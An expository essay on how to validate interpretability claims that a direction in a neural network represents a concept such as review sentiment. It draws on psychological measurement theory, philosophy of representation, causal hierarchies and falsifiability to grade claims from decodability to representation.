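# Validity criteria for claims that neural networks represent particular concepts

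## What it means to claim that a network represents a concept

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that studies what happens inside a trained neural network. Many of its findings are claims that part of a network represents a particular concept, such as the sentiment of a text, the truth of a statement or the state of a game board. The inside of a network is only numbers, and people make sense of them by attaching concepts to some of them. A claim's validity depends on whether the attached concept is the right one. Psychologists also name things they cannot see. They have argued about validity for about a century, and much of what they worked out also applies to neural networks.

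### From a review to a score

A language model is a network trained to predict the next word of a text. Given a customer's review of a kettle, the model splits the text into words and pieces of words, turns each piece into a long list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer does simple arithmetic on the numbers from the layer before it. Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, characterizes a network by its architecture, an objective function that measures how well it does its task, and a learning rule that adjusts its connections to raise that measure. No one defines sentiment for the network, so if it has acquired the concept, it did so because sentiment helps to predict words.

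The numbers that a layer produces for a given input are the layer's activation. Since the list has a fixed length, one can treat it as a vector, a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries (often thousands). A direction is a line in that space. Write h(x) for the activation of a middle layer on review x, and w for a vector of length one that points along the line. The review's score is then

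s(x) = w · h(x) = w₁h₁(x) + w₂h₂(x) + … + wₙhₙ(x),

which is how far the activation lies along the line. Suppose a researcher finds a line on which pleased customers' reviews score high and angry customers' reviews score low, and reports that "this direction in a middle layer represents the sentiment of a review".

The usual way to find such a line is with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a concept from activations. The researcher collects some thousands of reviews labelled positive or negative, records the activation for each, and fits a formula such as

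P(positive) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·s(x) + b)),

choosing w, a and b so that the probabilities match the labels. The probe's accuracy on reviews it has not seen is the concept's decodability. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, describes a close relative from image recognition, in which the user supplies pictures that show a concept and random pictures for contrast, and the method takes the vector perpendicular to the plane that best separates the two sets of activations.

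A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels to express each activation as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Each item, called a feature, is a direction. A researcher might read the texts on which a feature is most active, notice that they are all very positive reviews, and label the feature "positive sentiment". A person supplies the name in both methods, before the search with a probe and after it with a sparse autoencoder.

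Both of these methods only observe the model's internal states, whereas an intervention changes one. The researcher replaces h(x) with h(x) + αw, where α sets the size of the change, and checks whether the model then continues the review in a warmer tone.

### Vehicle and content

The researcher's sentence has two parts, and either can be wrong while the other is right. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay by a philosopher for interpretability researchers, calls them the vehicle and the content, terms taken from the philosophy of cognitive science. The vehicle is the internal state that does the representing, here the direction. The content is what the vehicle stands for, here the sentiment of the review. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content.

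Much of the technical literature uses the word "feature" for both vehicle and content. The essay takes its examples from well-known interpretability papers. Olah and colleagues, for instance, write of features connected by weights, which puts features inside the network, but also of neurons that recognize "dog related features, including heads", which puts them in the photograph. "The model has a sentiment feature" is ambiguous in the same way. If the feature is an item in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, the sentence names a vehicle whose content still has to be established.

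Poldrack recounts a long-running dispute in neuroscience in which the vehicle is agreed but its content is not. In 1997 Kanwisher and colleagues proposed that a region on the underside of the temporal lobe was specialized for faces, because it responded more strongly to faces than to other objects. They named it the fusiform face area. Gauthier and colleagues then found that the region also became active when car experts looked at cars and bird-watchers looked at birds, and took this to mean that it served expert recognition in general. Haxby and colleagues could use activity patterns in the supposedly face-selective region to distinguish cats, scissors and chairs. More pictures of faces would not have settled whether the region was specialized for faces or for expertise, since humans are experts on faces.

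The same problem can arise for the sentiment direction, which might represent politeness or the presence of words of praise. Räz explains that labelled examples leave this open because they fix a concept's extension, the things that fall under it, but only partly fix its meaning. An image network may respond to a shiny tube with horizontal bars in a patch where a human sees an aeroplane. Among five thousand kettle reviews, "positive" and "contains more praise words than complaint words" could pick out almost the same set.

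The word "represents" also implies more than correlation, because an internal state that represents something can be right or wrong about it (philosophers disagree about what else representation requires). Suppose the review "Wonderful, it leaked on the first day" scores high on the direction. The score alone doesn't show whether the direction represents sentiment and is wrong about this review, or represents cheerful vocabulary and is right.

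### Why this resembles a test of anxiety

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, give an example that closely resembles the sentiment claim. Suppose scores on test X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. This correlation needs interpretation only when someone offers it as evidence that X measures proneness to anxiety. X might instead measure academic aspiration, in which case a threat to the students' money should give a different result. Cronbach and Meehl then imagine further evidence that would support the anxiety interpretation. X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. Patients with anxiety states have the highest average scores and psychopathic personalities the lowest. X has almost no correlation with social class or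 vocational aim, which makes aspiration an unlikely explanation.

A probe that recovers star ratings from activations shows a correlation. It supports the claim that a direction in the activations predicts star ratings, which can be checked against the data. The claim that the direction represents sentiment goes further, because sentiment is a construct, a property inferred from measurements rather than observed directly. The direction might instead represent another property that correlates with star ratings.

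Sentiment shouldn't be defined as the star rating, because a rating is an imperfect sign of what the reviewer thought. Someone who loves a kettle may still give it three stars because it arrived late. Cronbach and Meehl point out that the criterion may be no more valid than the test, and they treat too close a match as a warning. An intelligence item that correlated 0.95 with age among schoolchildren, for example, would be suspect. By the same reasoning, a probe that matches star ratings almost perfectly may be picking up the words "five stars" in the text. They also describe how a measure can come to be trusted more than its criterion. People first trusted thermometers because they agreed with the human sense of warmth, then relied on them instead of that sense because the readings were more regular and fitted a theory of heat. A sentiment direction could in principle come to deserve more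 trust than the labels that produced it, but accuracy on those labels could never be the reason.

Interpretability researchers can record everything inside a network and alter a single quantity in it, as often as their budget allows, which psychologists cannot do with a student's head. Researchers therefore have far more evidence available, but they still have to interpret all of it.

### Three accounts of validity

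Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a measurement as measuring the named construct. Researchers disagree about what the evidence must establish. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts as they apply to benchmarks, the test sets developers use to compare language models. These accounts also apply to activations, with somewhat different results.

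For Cronbach and Meehl, a construct gets its meaning from its place in a nomological network, a set of laws that relate constructs to one another and to observable things. The laws may be statistical and the network may be incomplete, but at least some of the laws must involve observables. Researchers validate a test by deriving predictions from the network and checking them. Someone defending the sentiment claim would therefore have to specify how sentiment behaves. For example, it rises with star ratings, reverses when "not" turns a compliment into a complaint, stays the same when a review is translated into French, and has no lawful relation to the brand of kettle being reviewed. The scores should then show the same pattern. People who use the construct must also accept substantially the same nomological network. If one researcher uses "sentiment" to mean the tone of the wording and another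 uses it to mean the customer's verdict on the product, the same evidence may convince the first that the claim is true and the second that it is false. Borsboom objects that psychology has few nomological networks definite enough to fix a term's meaning. Freiesleben replies that this is a weakness of practice and that it can be fixed for language models, because running one model through many tests is easier than doing the same with one group of people.

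Samuel Messick and Michael Kane shift the question from the construct to what people do with the score. Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* defines validity as a judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions based on a score, including their social consequences. Validity is therefore a property of what the scores mean, not of the test. *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) turns this into a procedure in which an evaluator sets out every inference between the response and the conclusion, then checks that the argument is complete and each inference plausible. Suppose a shop sorts its post by the sentiment score. It would have to infer the customer's attitude from the score in kettle reviews, extend that inference to emails and phone transcripts, and then use the result to decide whom to call back. The first inference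 may hold even if the second fails, so the same direction can be valid for one use and invalid for another, which seems right. But Freiesleben objects that the account offers little help in working out what sentiment *is*, and that validity depends on so many considerations that it is hard to tell where anyone has established it.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, think the existing discussion of validity is mistaken. They argue that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variation in the scores. Borsboom's doctoral thesis, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, adds that validity in this sense has no degrees, and that correlation is not enough, because if it were, everything would measure everything else to some extent. On this view, research should study how the attribute affects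 the score. For the sentiment claim, that means tracing how a customer's displeasure affects the words of the review, and how those words move the activation along the line. Researchers must also decide whether the attribute is the sentiment of the review or the network's own estimate of it, a decision the other accounts let them postpone. Few would dispute that the review has a sentiment, but whether the network has its own estimate of it is still in question. Freiesleben considers the existence condition too demanding for capabilities such as reasoning, because interpretability has so far found mechanisms mainly for narrow things like the city of Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge or addition.

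That objection has less force here, because sentiment is more like Paris than like reasoning, and a researcher with access to the activations can intervene on them, whereas a benchmark only records answers. Freiesleben prefers the nomological account for benchmarks but notes a proposal to treat the three accounts as complementary, which seems right for representation claims. A direction's scores might rise and fall with everything that sentiment should rise and fall with, even though removing the direction leaves every output of the model unchanged. Such a direction could pass Cronbach and Meehl's test as a measure of the sentiment of reviews, and Kane's test for use in sorting them. It could even pass Borsboom's test, since the reviews' sentiment does affect the scores. Passing these tests would not show that the network itself uses the direction.

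### Measuring too much and measuring too little

Messick names two threats to construct validity and holds that both are present in every assessment. One is construct-irrelevant variance, which is variation in scores caused by something other than the construct. His example is a test of subject knowledge that demands too much reading skill, so poor readers score lower than their knowledge warrants. Scores can also be too high, as when some pupils already know the passage in a comprehension test. Similarly, a sentiment direction that also responded to exclamation marks would score sober writing too low and excitable writing too high.

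The opposite fault, construct underrepresentation, occurs when a measurement captures only part of the concept it is named for. A direction that responded only to emotional words would score the review "The handle came off in my hand" as neutral, though no reader would. One direction can easily have both faults, and high accuracy can hide them if most reviews in the test set are emotional.

Correlations can roughly bound how much of a measure's variance reflects the intended concept. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a proposed creativity test that correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, at least 0.40² = 16 per cent of the test's reliable variance is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory problem that requires some creativity, a tentative lower bound on the relevant share is 0.60² = 36 per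 cent. This bound is tentative because the test and the problem might share something other than creativity. The relevant share then seems to lie between 36 and 84 per cent. The same arithmetic applies to a sentiment score that correlates with review length, provided that the researcher defines sentiment as independent of length.

Whether something is relevant to a concept depends on how the concept is defined. Messick observes that skill in communicating mathematical ideas is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but is part of the broader construct that American mathematics teachers call mathematical power. Similarly, whether anger at the courier is part of the sentiment of a kettle review depends on how the researcher defined sentiment, preferably before looking at the scores. Psychologists have systematic ways of separating a trait from related traits and from the method of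 measuring it. One is the multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table that crosses several traits with several methods.

### When someone relies on the claim

People increasingly want to use such directions to audit models before release or monitor them in use, where a mislabeled direction can lead to a wrong decision. Suppose a retailer's language model answers customers' messages, and a program alerts staff whenever the score on a "sentiment" direction falls below a threshold. If the direction actually represents rude vocabulary, a polite customer who reports an electric shock from her kettle triggers no alert, and the staff assume she is satisfied. An auditor who concludes that a model is honest because it scores low on a "deception" direction risks the same kind of error, with more serious consequences. Cronbach and Meehl require evidence that a test is valid before a practitioner bases a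 final decision on it. Until then, they allow the test only to suggest things about an individual that other evidence must confirm.

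## Deciding how strong a claim is being made

The retailer should ask for more or less evidence depending on what the researcher meant by "this direction represents the sentiment of a review". The sentence has at least four readings, and an experiment that shows whether one is true may not show whether the others are. A researcher who chooses the reading first knows which experiments to run.

### Four versions of the sentiment claim

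From weakest to strongest, the researcher might mean:

- Decodability: a probe can recover the sentiment of new reviews from this layer.
- Specificity: the score along this direction follows sentiment, and doesn't follow politeness, praise words or length when sentiment stays the same.
- Use: the model draws on this direction, as information about sentiment, when it produces its output.
- Representation: the direction stands for sentiment in the model's processing, so a particular score can be wrong about a particular review and lead the model astray.

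The retailer whose program alerts staff to unhappy customers needs specificity. The program reads the score directly, so whether the model uses it doesn't matter. An auditor who wants to know what drives the model's replies needs evidence of use. If an engineer says the model replied cheerfully to a furious customer because it misread the message, the engineer has made the representation claim, probably without realizing it.

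Evidence for a stronger version of a claim does not necessarily support the weaker versions. For example, changing a direction thought to represent sentiment might alter the model's replies only because the direction carries information about politeness. The model would then be using the direction, but not as information about sentiment. The use claim requires that the model use it as information about sentiment, so anyone who makes this claim also has to establish specificity.

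### Why information alone is too weak

Without some limit on the probe, the decodability claim is nearly empty. Write T for the sentiment label. The entropy H(T) measures uncertainty about the label in bits, and the mutual information

I(T; h) = H(T) − H(T | h)

is the amount by which knowing the activation reduces that uncertainty. With equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, H(T) is 1 bit. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, follows Pimentel and colleagues (2020) in using a probe to put a floor under I(T; h). A probe's cross-entropy loss is its penalty for giving the correct label a low probability. The expected loss can't fall below H(T | h), so an expected loss of 0.3 bits shows that the activation carries at least 0.7 bits about sentiment.

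The ceiling comes from a theorem called the data-processing inequality. The layer computes h from the text x and nothing else, so for anyone who already has x, h adds nothing about T. One can split the information that x and h jointly carry in two ways:

I(T; x, h) = I(T; x) + I(T; h | x) = I(T; h) + I(T; x | h).

Since I(T; h | x) is zero and I(T; x | h) can't be negative, I(T; h) is at most I(T; x), so no layer contains more information about sentiment than the review did. If a layer's activation is enough to reconstruct the review, the two quantities are equal for any T. Such a layer has complete information about sentiment, and also about whether the review contains an even number of the letter e, which nobody would say the network represents.

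Looking at a single score instead of a whole layer doesn't help. Even if the score is a position along a randomly chosen line, it identifies the review as long as no two reviews in the collection have the same score. Anyone can then look up that review's sentiment.

Layers differ in how easily a decoder can recover a concept from them, so a decodability claim has to name its decoder. "A linear probe recovers sentiment from this layer" is more informative than "this layer contains sentiment." Harding wants the probe to plausibly approximate how the network's later layers extract information from the activation. She suggests that it should be linear and no larger than necessary, though she considers both limits provisional and a full account an open problem.

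### Harding's three criteria

Harding takes conditions on representation that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept and turns them into three criteria a researcher can test, namely information, use and misrepresentation. She divides the network at the layer being studied, so that the earlier layers produce the activation and the later ones turn it into an output. She also specifies a task, such as answering customers, and a measure of how good each output is.

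The information criterion requires activations to carry information about the concept. They meet it if one can train a probe on them whose loss on new inputs falls below a chosen threshold. The probe must work across many inputs, because a single activation is informative only relative to some way of decoding it.

The use criterion requires that the network use this information to perform the task. To test it, the researcher alters the activation so that every plausible probe for the concept becomes less certain, while probes for other concepts give roughly the same answers as before. Harding calls this an ablation. If the network uses the information, its output should get worse in the way one would expect from losing that particular concept. In her example, a model has to continue "the man with the children". Before the ablation, it puts 99 per cent of its probability on "is" and 1 per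 cent on "are". If it then splits its probability evenly, it was using information about whether the subject is singular. If it switches to "was" at 99 per cent and "were" at 1 per cent, it may perform just as badly, but it still distinguishes singular from plural and has lost something else.

A model misrepresents something when its activations carry the relevant information in general, but one activation leads the later layers to treat its input as something it isn't. If no probe can recover sentiment from any of the reviews, the model has no representation of sentiment that could be wrong. The test for misrepresentation is to correct the activation, moving the probes' predictions towards the true label while again holding other concepts steady, and see whether the output improves. Harding imagines that BERT, an older language model, wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room"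 to be ungrammatical, and that someone explains the error by saying the model took "waltzes" as a verb. If that is the explanation, correcting the activation towards "noun" should make the model more likely to accept the sentence.

The same test applies to "Wonderful, it leaked on the first day", the review that scored high on the sentiment direction. Suppose the retailer's model replies, "So glad you love it!" The researcher changes the activation until the sentiment probes classify the review as negative, while keeping the outputs of the probes for cheerful vocabulary, politeness and topic the same. If the model now apologizes, that is evidence that the high score was a mistake about sentiment. It may be impossible to change the sentiment probes' output without changing the output for cheerful vocabulary. Harding allows that in some such cases it may be indeterminate which of the two the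 activation represents.

No one can train a probe for every other concept, so in practice researchers control for the ones that appear in a plausible rival explanation. Harding accepts this and treats her definitions as an ideal that real experiments approach to different degrees. She treats the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as strictly necessary and sufficient conditions.

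### What makes a score a mistake

The representation claim needs a standard of correctness, which correlations can't supply. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain why with a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state responds to dogs, and also to horses in poor light. We could say that it represents dogs and is sometimes wrong, or that it represents "dogs or badly lit horses" and is never wrong. Both descriptions fit the correlations. For the sentiment direction, "positive, or sarcastic in cheerful words" might even fit the scores better than "positive".

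A common answer, known as teleosemantics, is that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. In animals, the function comes from evolution. Landau and Keren point to the philosopher Nicholas Shea, whose version also lets functions arise through learning and design, so it can apply to trained networks. Harding draws on Shea too, but she stipulates the task so that she doesn't have to settle whether a network's internal states mean anything apart from human interpretation. A representation claim is incomplete without a specified task, because the choice of task can change what counts as an error. A positive score for the sarcastic review is an error if the task is to answer customers, but it may not be if the task is to predict the next word, since a sarcastic reviewer may well keep using cheerful words.

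Richmond argues in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?* that one can explain what representational language does for neuroscience without first settling what representation is. On his account, the language lets scientists use the structure of one domain as a model of another. For example, researchers describe the gears of the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek astronomical calculator, in terms of the moon's motion, and this helps them whether or not the gears "really" represent the moon. Someone who accepts this argument could drop the claim that a network represents a concept. They would still need evidence of specificity and use, because a model of the network in terms of sentiment is a bad one if the network is responding to politeness.

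### Other accounts of the same thing

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, requires less than Harding does and sets no condition about error. For him, part of a network represents a concept if it becomes active when the input contains an instance of the concept (coactivation) and if removing or manipulating it removes or changes the concept's role in the prediction (functional role). He has in mind the way parts of scientific models represent things, as m represents mass in Newton's law of gravity.

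Well-known findings have trouble meeting even these two conditions. In network dissection, Bau and colleagues compared the image regions that activate one channel of an image network (a set of units that apply the same filter across the picture) with the regions that people had labelled with a concept. They scored each match by dividing the regions' overlap by the total area they cover together. Freiesleben points out that the threshold for a match was 4 per cent, and that even the best examples displayed reached only about 30 per cent. In one network, up to 37 channels matched "airplane". When a follow-up study removed units, performance on the associated class fell by only about 8 per cent on average, though by 50 per cent in one extreme case. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably don't represent human concepts in single units. They might still represent them as directions, since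 a direction can combine thousands of units.

Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, took their standards from Fodor's theory of what concepts have to be. They generated simple pictures, each combining one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two kinds of outline, and gave each of the 18 combinations a nonsense name such as "dax". They then tested five image networks, with linear classifiers to name the pictures and to detect the separate features:

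- Grounding: if a visible feature changes, the name should change as it would for an ideal human observer. The networks named about 98 per cent of the pictures correctly.
- Type: a detector for "vertical" trained on some combinations should recognize "vertical" in combinations it has not seen. Accuracy was around 75 per cent when the detectors trained on the narrowest range of examples, and higher with more variety.
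- Modularity: removing layout from the activation should leave shape and outline readable. The networks largely passed.
- Causality: removing layout should leave the system guessing between names that differ only in layout. All five networks failed, because the classifier went on telling those names apart far better than chance.

The same requirements would apply to the sentiment direction. For example, a probe trained on kettle reviews should also work on toaster reviews, and the model should still be able to identify the product being reviewed after the direction is removed.

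A more sceptical view is that a network represents things only as a whole. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, distinguishes two meanings of "representation". In the functional sense, common in AI research and neuroscience, a representation is an internal state with identifiable effects on behaviour. In the relational sense, common in the philosophy of science, a model represents a target by resembling or corresponding to it. Duede holds that deep networks represent their targets in the relational sense, but only as highly idealized models do, and that researchers lack good reason to match individual units, layers or weights with individual aspects of the world. He examines a strong reading of "distributed" representation, in which every weight contributes to every content. If this reading is right, only the entire function the network computes could represent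 anything in particular, so no direction could represent sentiment in the relational sense.

This argument is stronger against weights than against activations. The sentiment score depends on every weight that feeds into it, but it is still a single number that a researcher can change while leaving the rest of the activation alone. The researcher can then test whether the change affects the tone of the reply and little else. Duede also accepts that full distribution is compatible with representation in the functional sense, which is the sense Harding's criteria address.

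### Where the accounts disagree

The interpretation of Lovering and Pavlick's failed causality test depends heavily on how representation is defined. After they removed the most prominent direction for layout, the layout detector performed close to chance, but the classifier that names the pictures could still use layout. By Freiesleben's definition, the removed direction doesn't represent layout because it lacks the functional role. For Harding, the result could be a false negative, because her ablation has to weaken every plausible way of reading the concept, and a simple linear classifier could evidently still read it. Those who think that networks represent only as wholes would have expected removing one direction to have little effect.

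Lovering and Pavlick call the result a failure but don't attribute it to the networks' representations. Their tests apply to a whole system, including the method for removing concepts, so the same activations might pass with a better method. That is reasonable for a test of a system, but it makes it harder to draw conclusions about the network itself. The result shows that removing this one direction was not enough, but the network may still use layout.

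The accounts also treat errors differently. If the model takes the leaking kettle for a purchase the customer is happy with, it scores lower on Lovering and Pavlick's grounding test, which only compares the model's labels with the true ones. Lovering and Pavlick acknowledge, though, that someone who mistakes a cat for a skunk can still have the concept of a cat. For Harding, the same error can be evidence for the representation claim, provided that correcting the activation also corrects the reply. Freiesleben's conditions do not give errors a special role.

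The accounts would also disagree about a direction that mixes sentiment with politeness. It could satisfy coactivation and functional role for both concepts. If removing sentiment also removed politeness, the direction would fail the modularity test, and by Harding's standards the researcher would not yet have done a proper ablation. The two stricter accounts are more useful for a retailer worried about polite customers reporting dangerous kettles.

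### Matching the wording to the evidence

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) focus on the evidence for a claim, using a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels and holds that evidence from one level can't by itself answer a question from the next.

Claims of association are about which things occur together. Joshi and colleagues give an invented example in which a linear probe predicts sentiment from layer 12 with 92 per cent accuracy. They would let the researcher write "sentiment is linearly decodable from layer 12", but not "the model represents sentiment at layer 12", because the model may never use the information, or something else in the text may affect both the activation and the output.

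Intervention concerns what happens when a researcher changes the activation. In Pearl's notation, the researcher compares p(y), the usual distribution of outputs, with p(y | do(h := h′)), the distribution after setting the activation to h′ and letting the rest of the network run. A difference can support the claim that changing this activation changes the tone of replies under the conditions tested, but not that the activation is the sentiment mechanism, since other routes through the network might have the same effect. For instance, if adding a direction makes the model more polite, the researcher has found a way to control politeness. Joshi and colleagues think more evidence is needed to show that the direction is a variable the model itself computes with.

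A counterfactual question is about one case that has already happened. For example, if a model replied cheerfully to a review, would it have apologized if the review's score had been lower? Joshi and colleagues argue that answering such a question requires a causal model that specifies what stays fixed, and that most interpretability experiments lack one. This seems too strict when the same input always produces the same output, because a researcher can rerun the review with only the score changed. But the rerun only shows how the reply depends on the score. To conclude that the model would have apologized had it registered the review as negative, the researcher also needs to know that the new score changed the sentiment the model registered rather than something else. Joshi and colleagues list as an open question when this sort of experiment amounts to a true counterfactual.

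The hierarchy matches the four versions of the sentiment claim only roughly. Decodability is associational and use is interventional. Harding's test for misrepresentation is counterfactual because it concerns what would have happened with one particular input. Specificity has no single level, because a researcher can look for it by comparing existing reviews, which is association, or by rewriting reviews to change one property at a time, which is an intervention on the input. Pearl's levels concern cause and effect and don't determine which concept a state stands for, so a researcher can establish a counterfactual claim about a direction and still be wrong about which concept it represents.

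Overstatement appears to be common. Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 papers and compared the level of each method with the level of the language describing its result. The wording went beyond the evidence in 47 to 54 per cent of cases, depending on how conventional phrases are treated. Abstracts were no worse than the rest of the papers. In 23 cases the wording was two levels too high, typically because a paper described a probing result with a word like "encodes". Language models did most of the rating and agreed with one another only moderately. The coding scheme also classified "encodes" and "represents" as counterfactual language, so a claim could be rated as overstated even if its author meant only "decodable". The study therefore measures how a reader might interpret the wording, and Joshi and colleagues warn against citing it as evidence that the papers' findings are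 unreliable.

Authors can avoid much of this by choosing a weaker verb. For each version of the sentiment claim, the table lists the minimum evidence needed and wording that matches it.

| Claim | Minimum evidence | Wording it licenses |
|---|---|---|
| Decodability | A probe of a stated kind predicts the sentiment of new reviews better than a stated baseline. | "A linear probe can recover sentiment from this layer on kettle reviews." |
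| Specificity | The score follows sentiment when named rivals stay fixed, and barely moves when the rivals vary and sentiment stays fixed. | "On these reviews, the score tracks sentiment and not politeness, praise words or length." |
| Use | Changing sentiment along the direction, with the named rivals held steady, changes the output in the way a change of sentiment should. | "The model uses sentiment information along this direction when it answers these reviews." |
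| Representation | All of the above for a stated task, plus reviews where the score is wrong, the output suffers accordingly, and correcting the score improves it. | "For answering customers, this direction represents sentiment, and it misrepresents the sentiment of this review." |

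## Stating in advance what would refute the claim

Suppose the researcher settles on the specificity claim that, on these reviews, the score tracks sentiment and not politeness, praise words or length. Before running the deciding experiment, the researcher should write down which result would make them give up the claim. Otherwise, someone who already believes that the direction represents sentiment can interpret almost any result as support.

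### Confirmations and risky tests

The philosopher Karl Popper thought confirmations were easy to find for almost any theory. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), he compared Einstein's theory of gravity with Alfred Adler's psychology. Einstein's theory predicted how far the sun would bend starlight, so the astronomers who measured the bending during the 1919 eclipse could have refuted the theory. In Adler's theory, feelings of inferiority could explain both a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and a man who dies trying to save the child. Popper concluded that a theory gains support only from risky tests, where a result the theory rules out might well occur.

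Checking that the fifty highest-scoring kettle reviews are all enthusiastic is a weak test, because a direction that responded to exclamation marks would probably pick out mostly the same reviews.

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, made the idea more exact in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996). A claim passes a severe test if the result agrees with it and would very probably have agreed less well had the claim been false. That probability depends on how the claim is false. Suppose cheerful wording matches the customer's verdict in 95 of every 100 kettle reviews. A direction that responds only to cheerful wording would classify about 95 per cent of reviews correctly, and would almost certainly pass a test that requires 90 per cent. It would misclassify nearly all reviews whose wording and verdict conflict. Those reviews therefore provide a severe test against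 the cheerful-wording explanation, though they may be useless for ruling out that the direction responds to review length.

Morcos and Leavitt, in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), made Popper's demand explicit for this field, though they acknowledge earlier calls for rigour. One of their examples is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. Many such maps barely changed when other researchers gave the network random weights, and they resembled the output of a program that only finds edges. People find edges informative, so the maps looked convincing whether or not they revealed anything about the network.

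### When the test may be at fault

A failed test doesn't show what went wrong. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone, and the philosopher W. V. Quine extended the argument to knowledge in general in 1951. If H is the sentiment claim, A₁ to Aₙ are the experiment's auxiliary assumptions and O is the predicted result, the researcher is testing

(H and A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) implies O.

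If O doesn't occur, at least one item on the left is false, but it need not be H. Suppose the researcher rewrites 200 happy reviews as unhappy ones and the scores don't fall. The direction may not represent sentiment, the rewritten reviews may have been ambiguous, or careless labels may have led the probe to a poor direction in a layer that contains a better one. In an intervention, the prediction can also fail because the change αw was too small to affect the reply or so large that it garbled the text.

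Researchers can settle most of the auxiliary assumptions first. They can ask people who haven't seen the scores to label the rewritten reviews, and discard any whose labels differ. They can also run a positive control, which tests the whole procedure on a case where they already know the answer. For the sentiment claim, this might be a small network built to compute sentiment in a known place. The researchers agree beforehand that a failure to find sentiment in the real model will count against the claim if the procedure worked on the small network, but will mean little if it didn't.

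Duhem's point still applies, because sentiment may be easier to find in the small network than in the real one. But the excuse is now more specific, and researchers can test it by making the control harder.

### Writing the condition

Morcos and Leavitt show how to strengthen a vague hypothesis in steps, using the example of feature-selective neurons, which respond selectively to a feature such as curves. The claim that these neurons are the foundation of how deep neural networks function can't be refuted, because nobody has specified what it would mean for the claim to be false. The prediction that we should find such neurons could be refuted, but finding some is weak evidence unless we know how many to expect by chance. A better version predicts that disabling them will lower the network's accuracy. The strongest version predicts how much accuracy will fall and on which images. For example,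 disabling a curve neuron should hurt performance on round objects, in proportion to the neuron's selectivity for curves.

Mechanistic Validity's *Construct Validity*, a page from a website of standards for interpretability claims, reduces a refutation condition to a metric m, a threshold τ and a dataset D. The site's subject is circuits, sets of components that supposedly carry out a task together. For a circuit C, the condition reads

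if m(C, D) < τ, the claim is disconfirmed.

The condition "if the circuit doesn't work" has none of the three parts, and "if faithfulness is low" has no threshold. Failure on the prompts used to find the circuit doesn't qualify either, because the data must be new. In May 2026 the site's authors knew of no published circuit paper that had stated a quantitative condition in advance.

A condition for the sentiment claim might be:

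- Metric: the share of pairs in which the review with the favourable verdict scores higher than the one with the unfavourable verdict.
- Dataset: 400 new pairs of kettle reviews. The two reviews in a pair match in politeness, length and number of praise words, and three readers who haven't seen the scores agree on both verdicts.
- Threshold: 75 per cent. Below that, the researcher withdraws the specificity claim.

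A direction must rank 300 pairs correctly to pass, and one unrelated to the verdict would rank about 200 correctly, give or take 10. A direction that ranks 70 per cent of pairs correctly in the long run has less than a 2 per cent chance of passing, and one that ranks 80 per cent correctly has less than a 1 per cent chance of failing. With only 20 pairs, the 70 per cent direction would pass about 42 per cent of the time, so the size of the dataset matters as much as the threshold. The 75 per cent threshold is a judgement, and a retailer worried about electric shocks might insist on 95 per cent.

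This condition covers only half of the specificity claim. Testing the other half requires pairs of inputs that share a verdict but differ in politeness, praise words or length, and a limit on how much the score may differ within a pair. *When Circuits Are Too Broad* proposes "unit tests" that a researcher could turn into further conditions. For example, an effect should survive irrelevant rewording and disappear on closely matched inputs where the claim predicts no effect.

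### How a failed claim survives

The easiest way to avoid refutation is to change the metric. A researcher whose direction fails a test on ranked pairs can try average scores, then correlations, then test only the longer reviews. If each of 20 independent measures has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

Changing the metric is sometimes justified, and McCann (2026) describes doing so unusually openly in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*. McCann set four thresholds before analysing a small network trained on strings of brackets. One limited how far the network's output probabilities could depart from the algorithm it was supposed to implement. The result was 1.74 times the limit, and McCann reported a miss. Another required a correlation above 0.99 between the predicted and measured effects of altering single components.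 Across five trained copies of the network, the planned prediction method gave correlations between −0.63 and 0.59. McCann traced this to a weakness of the method in fully trained networks and switched to another, which gave correlations above 0.9995. McCann may well have been right to blame the original method, but the new predictions equal the measured effects by a mathematical identity, apart from small numerical errors, so the new test could not have failed, and McCann calls the pass tautological.

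Defenders of a failed claim can also avoid refutation by saying that the representation is "distributed" over many neurons. Radford and colleagues reported in 2017 that a single neuron tracked sentiment in a network trained to predict text. Donnelly and Roegiest later disabled that neuron and found, as Morcos and Leavitt recount, that the network could still detect sentiment almost as well as before. The network may spread sentiment over many neurons, but that is a new claim and needs its own test. Morcos and Leavitt include this alternative in their strongest hypothesis and give a way to test it. If networks rely more on directions that combine many neurons, removing such a direction should lower accuracy more than removing single neurons does.

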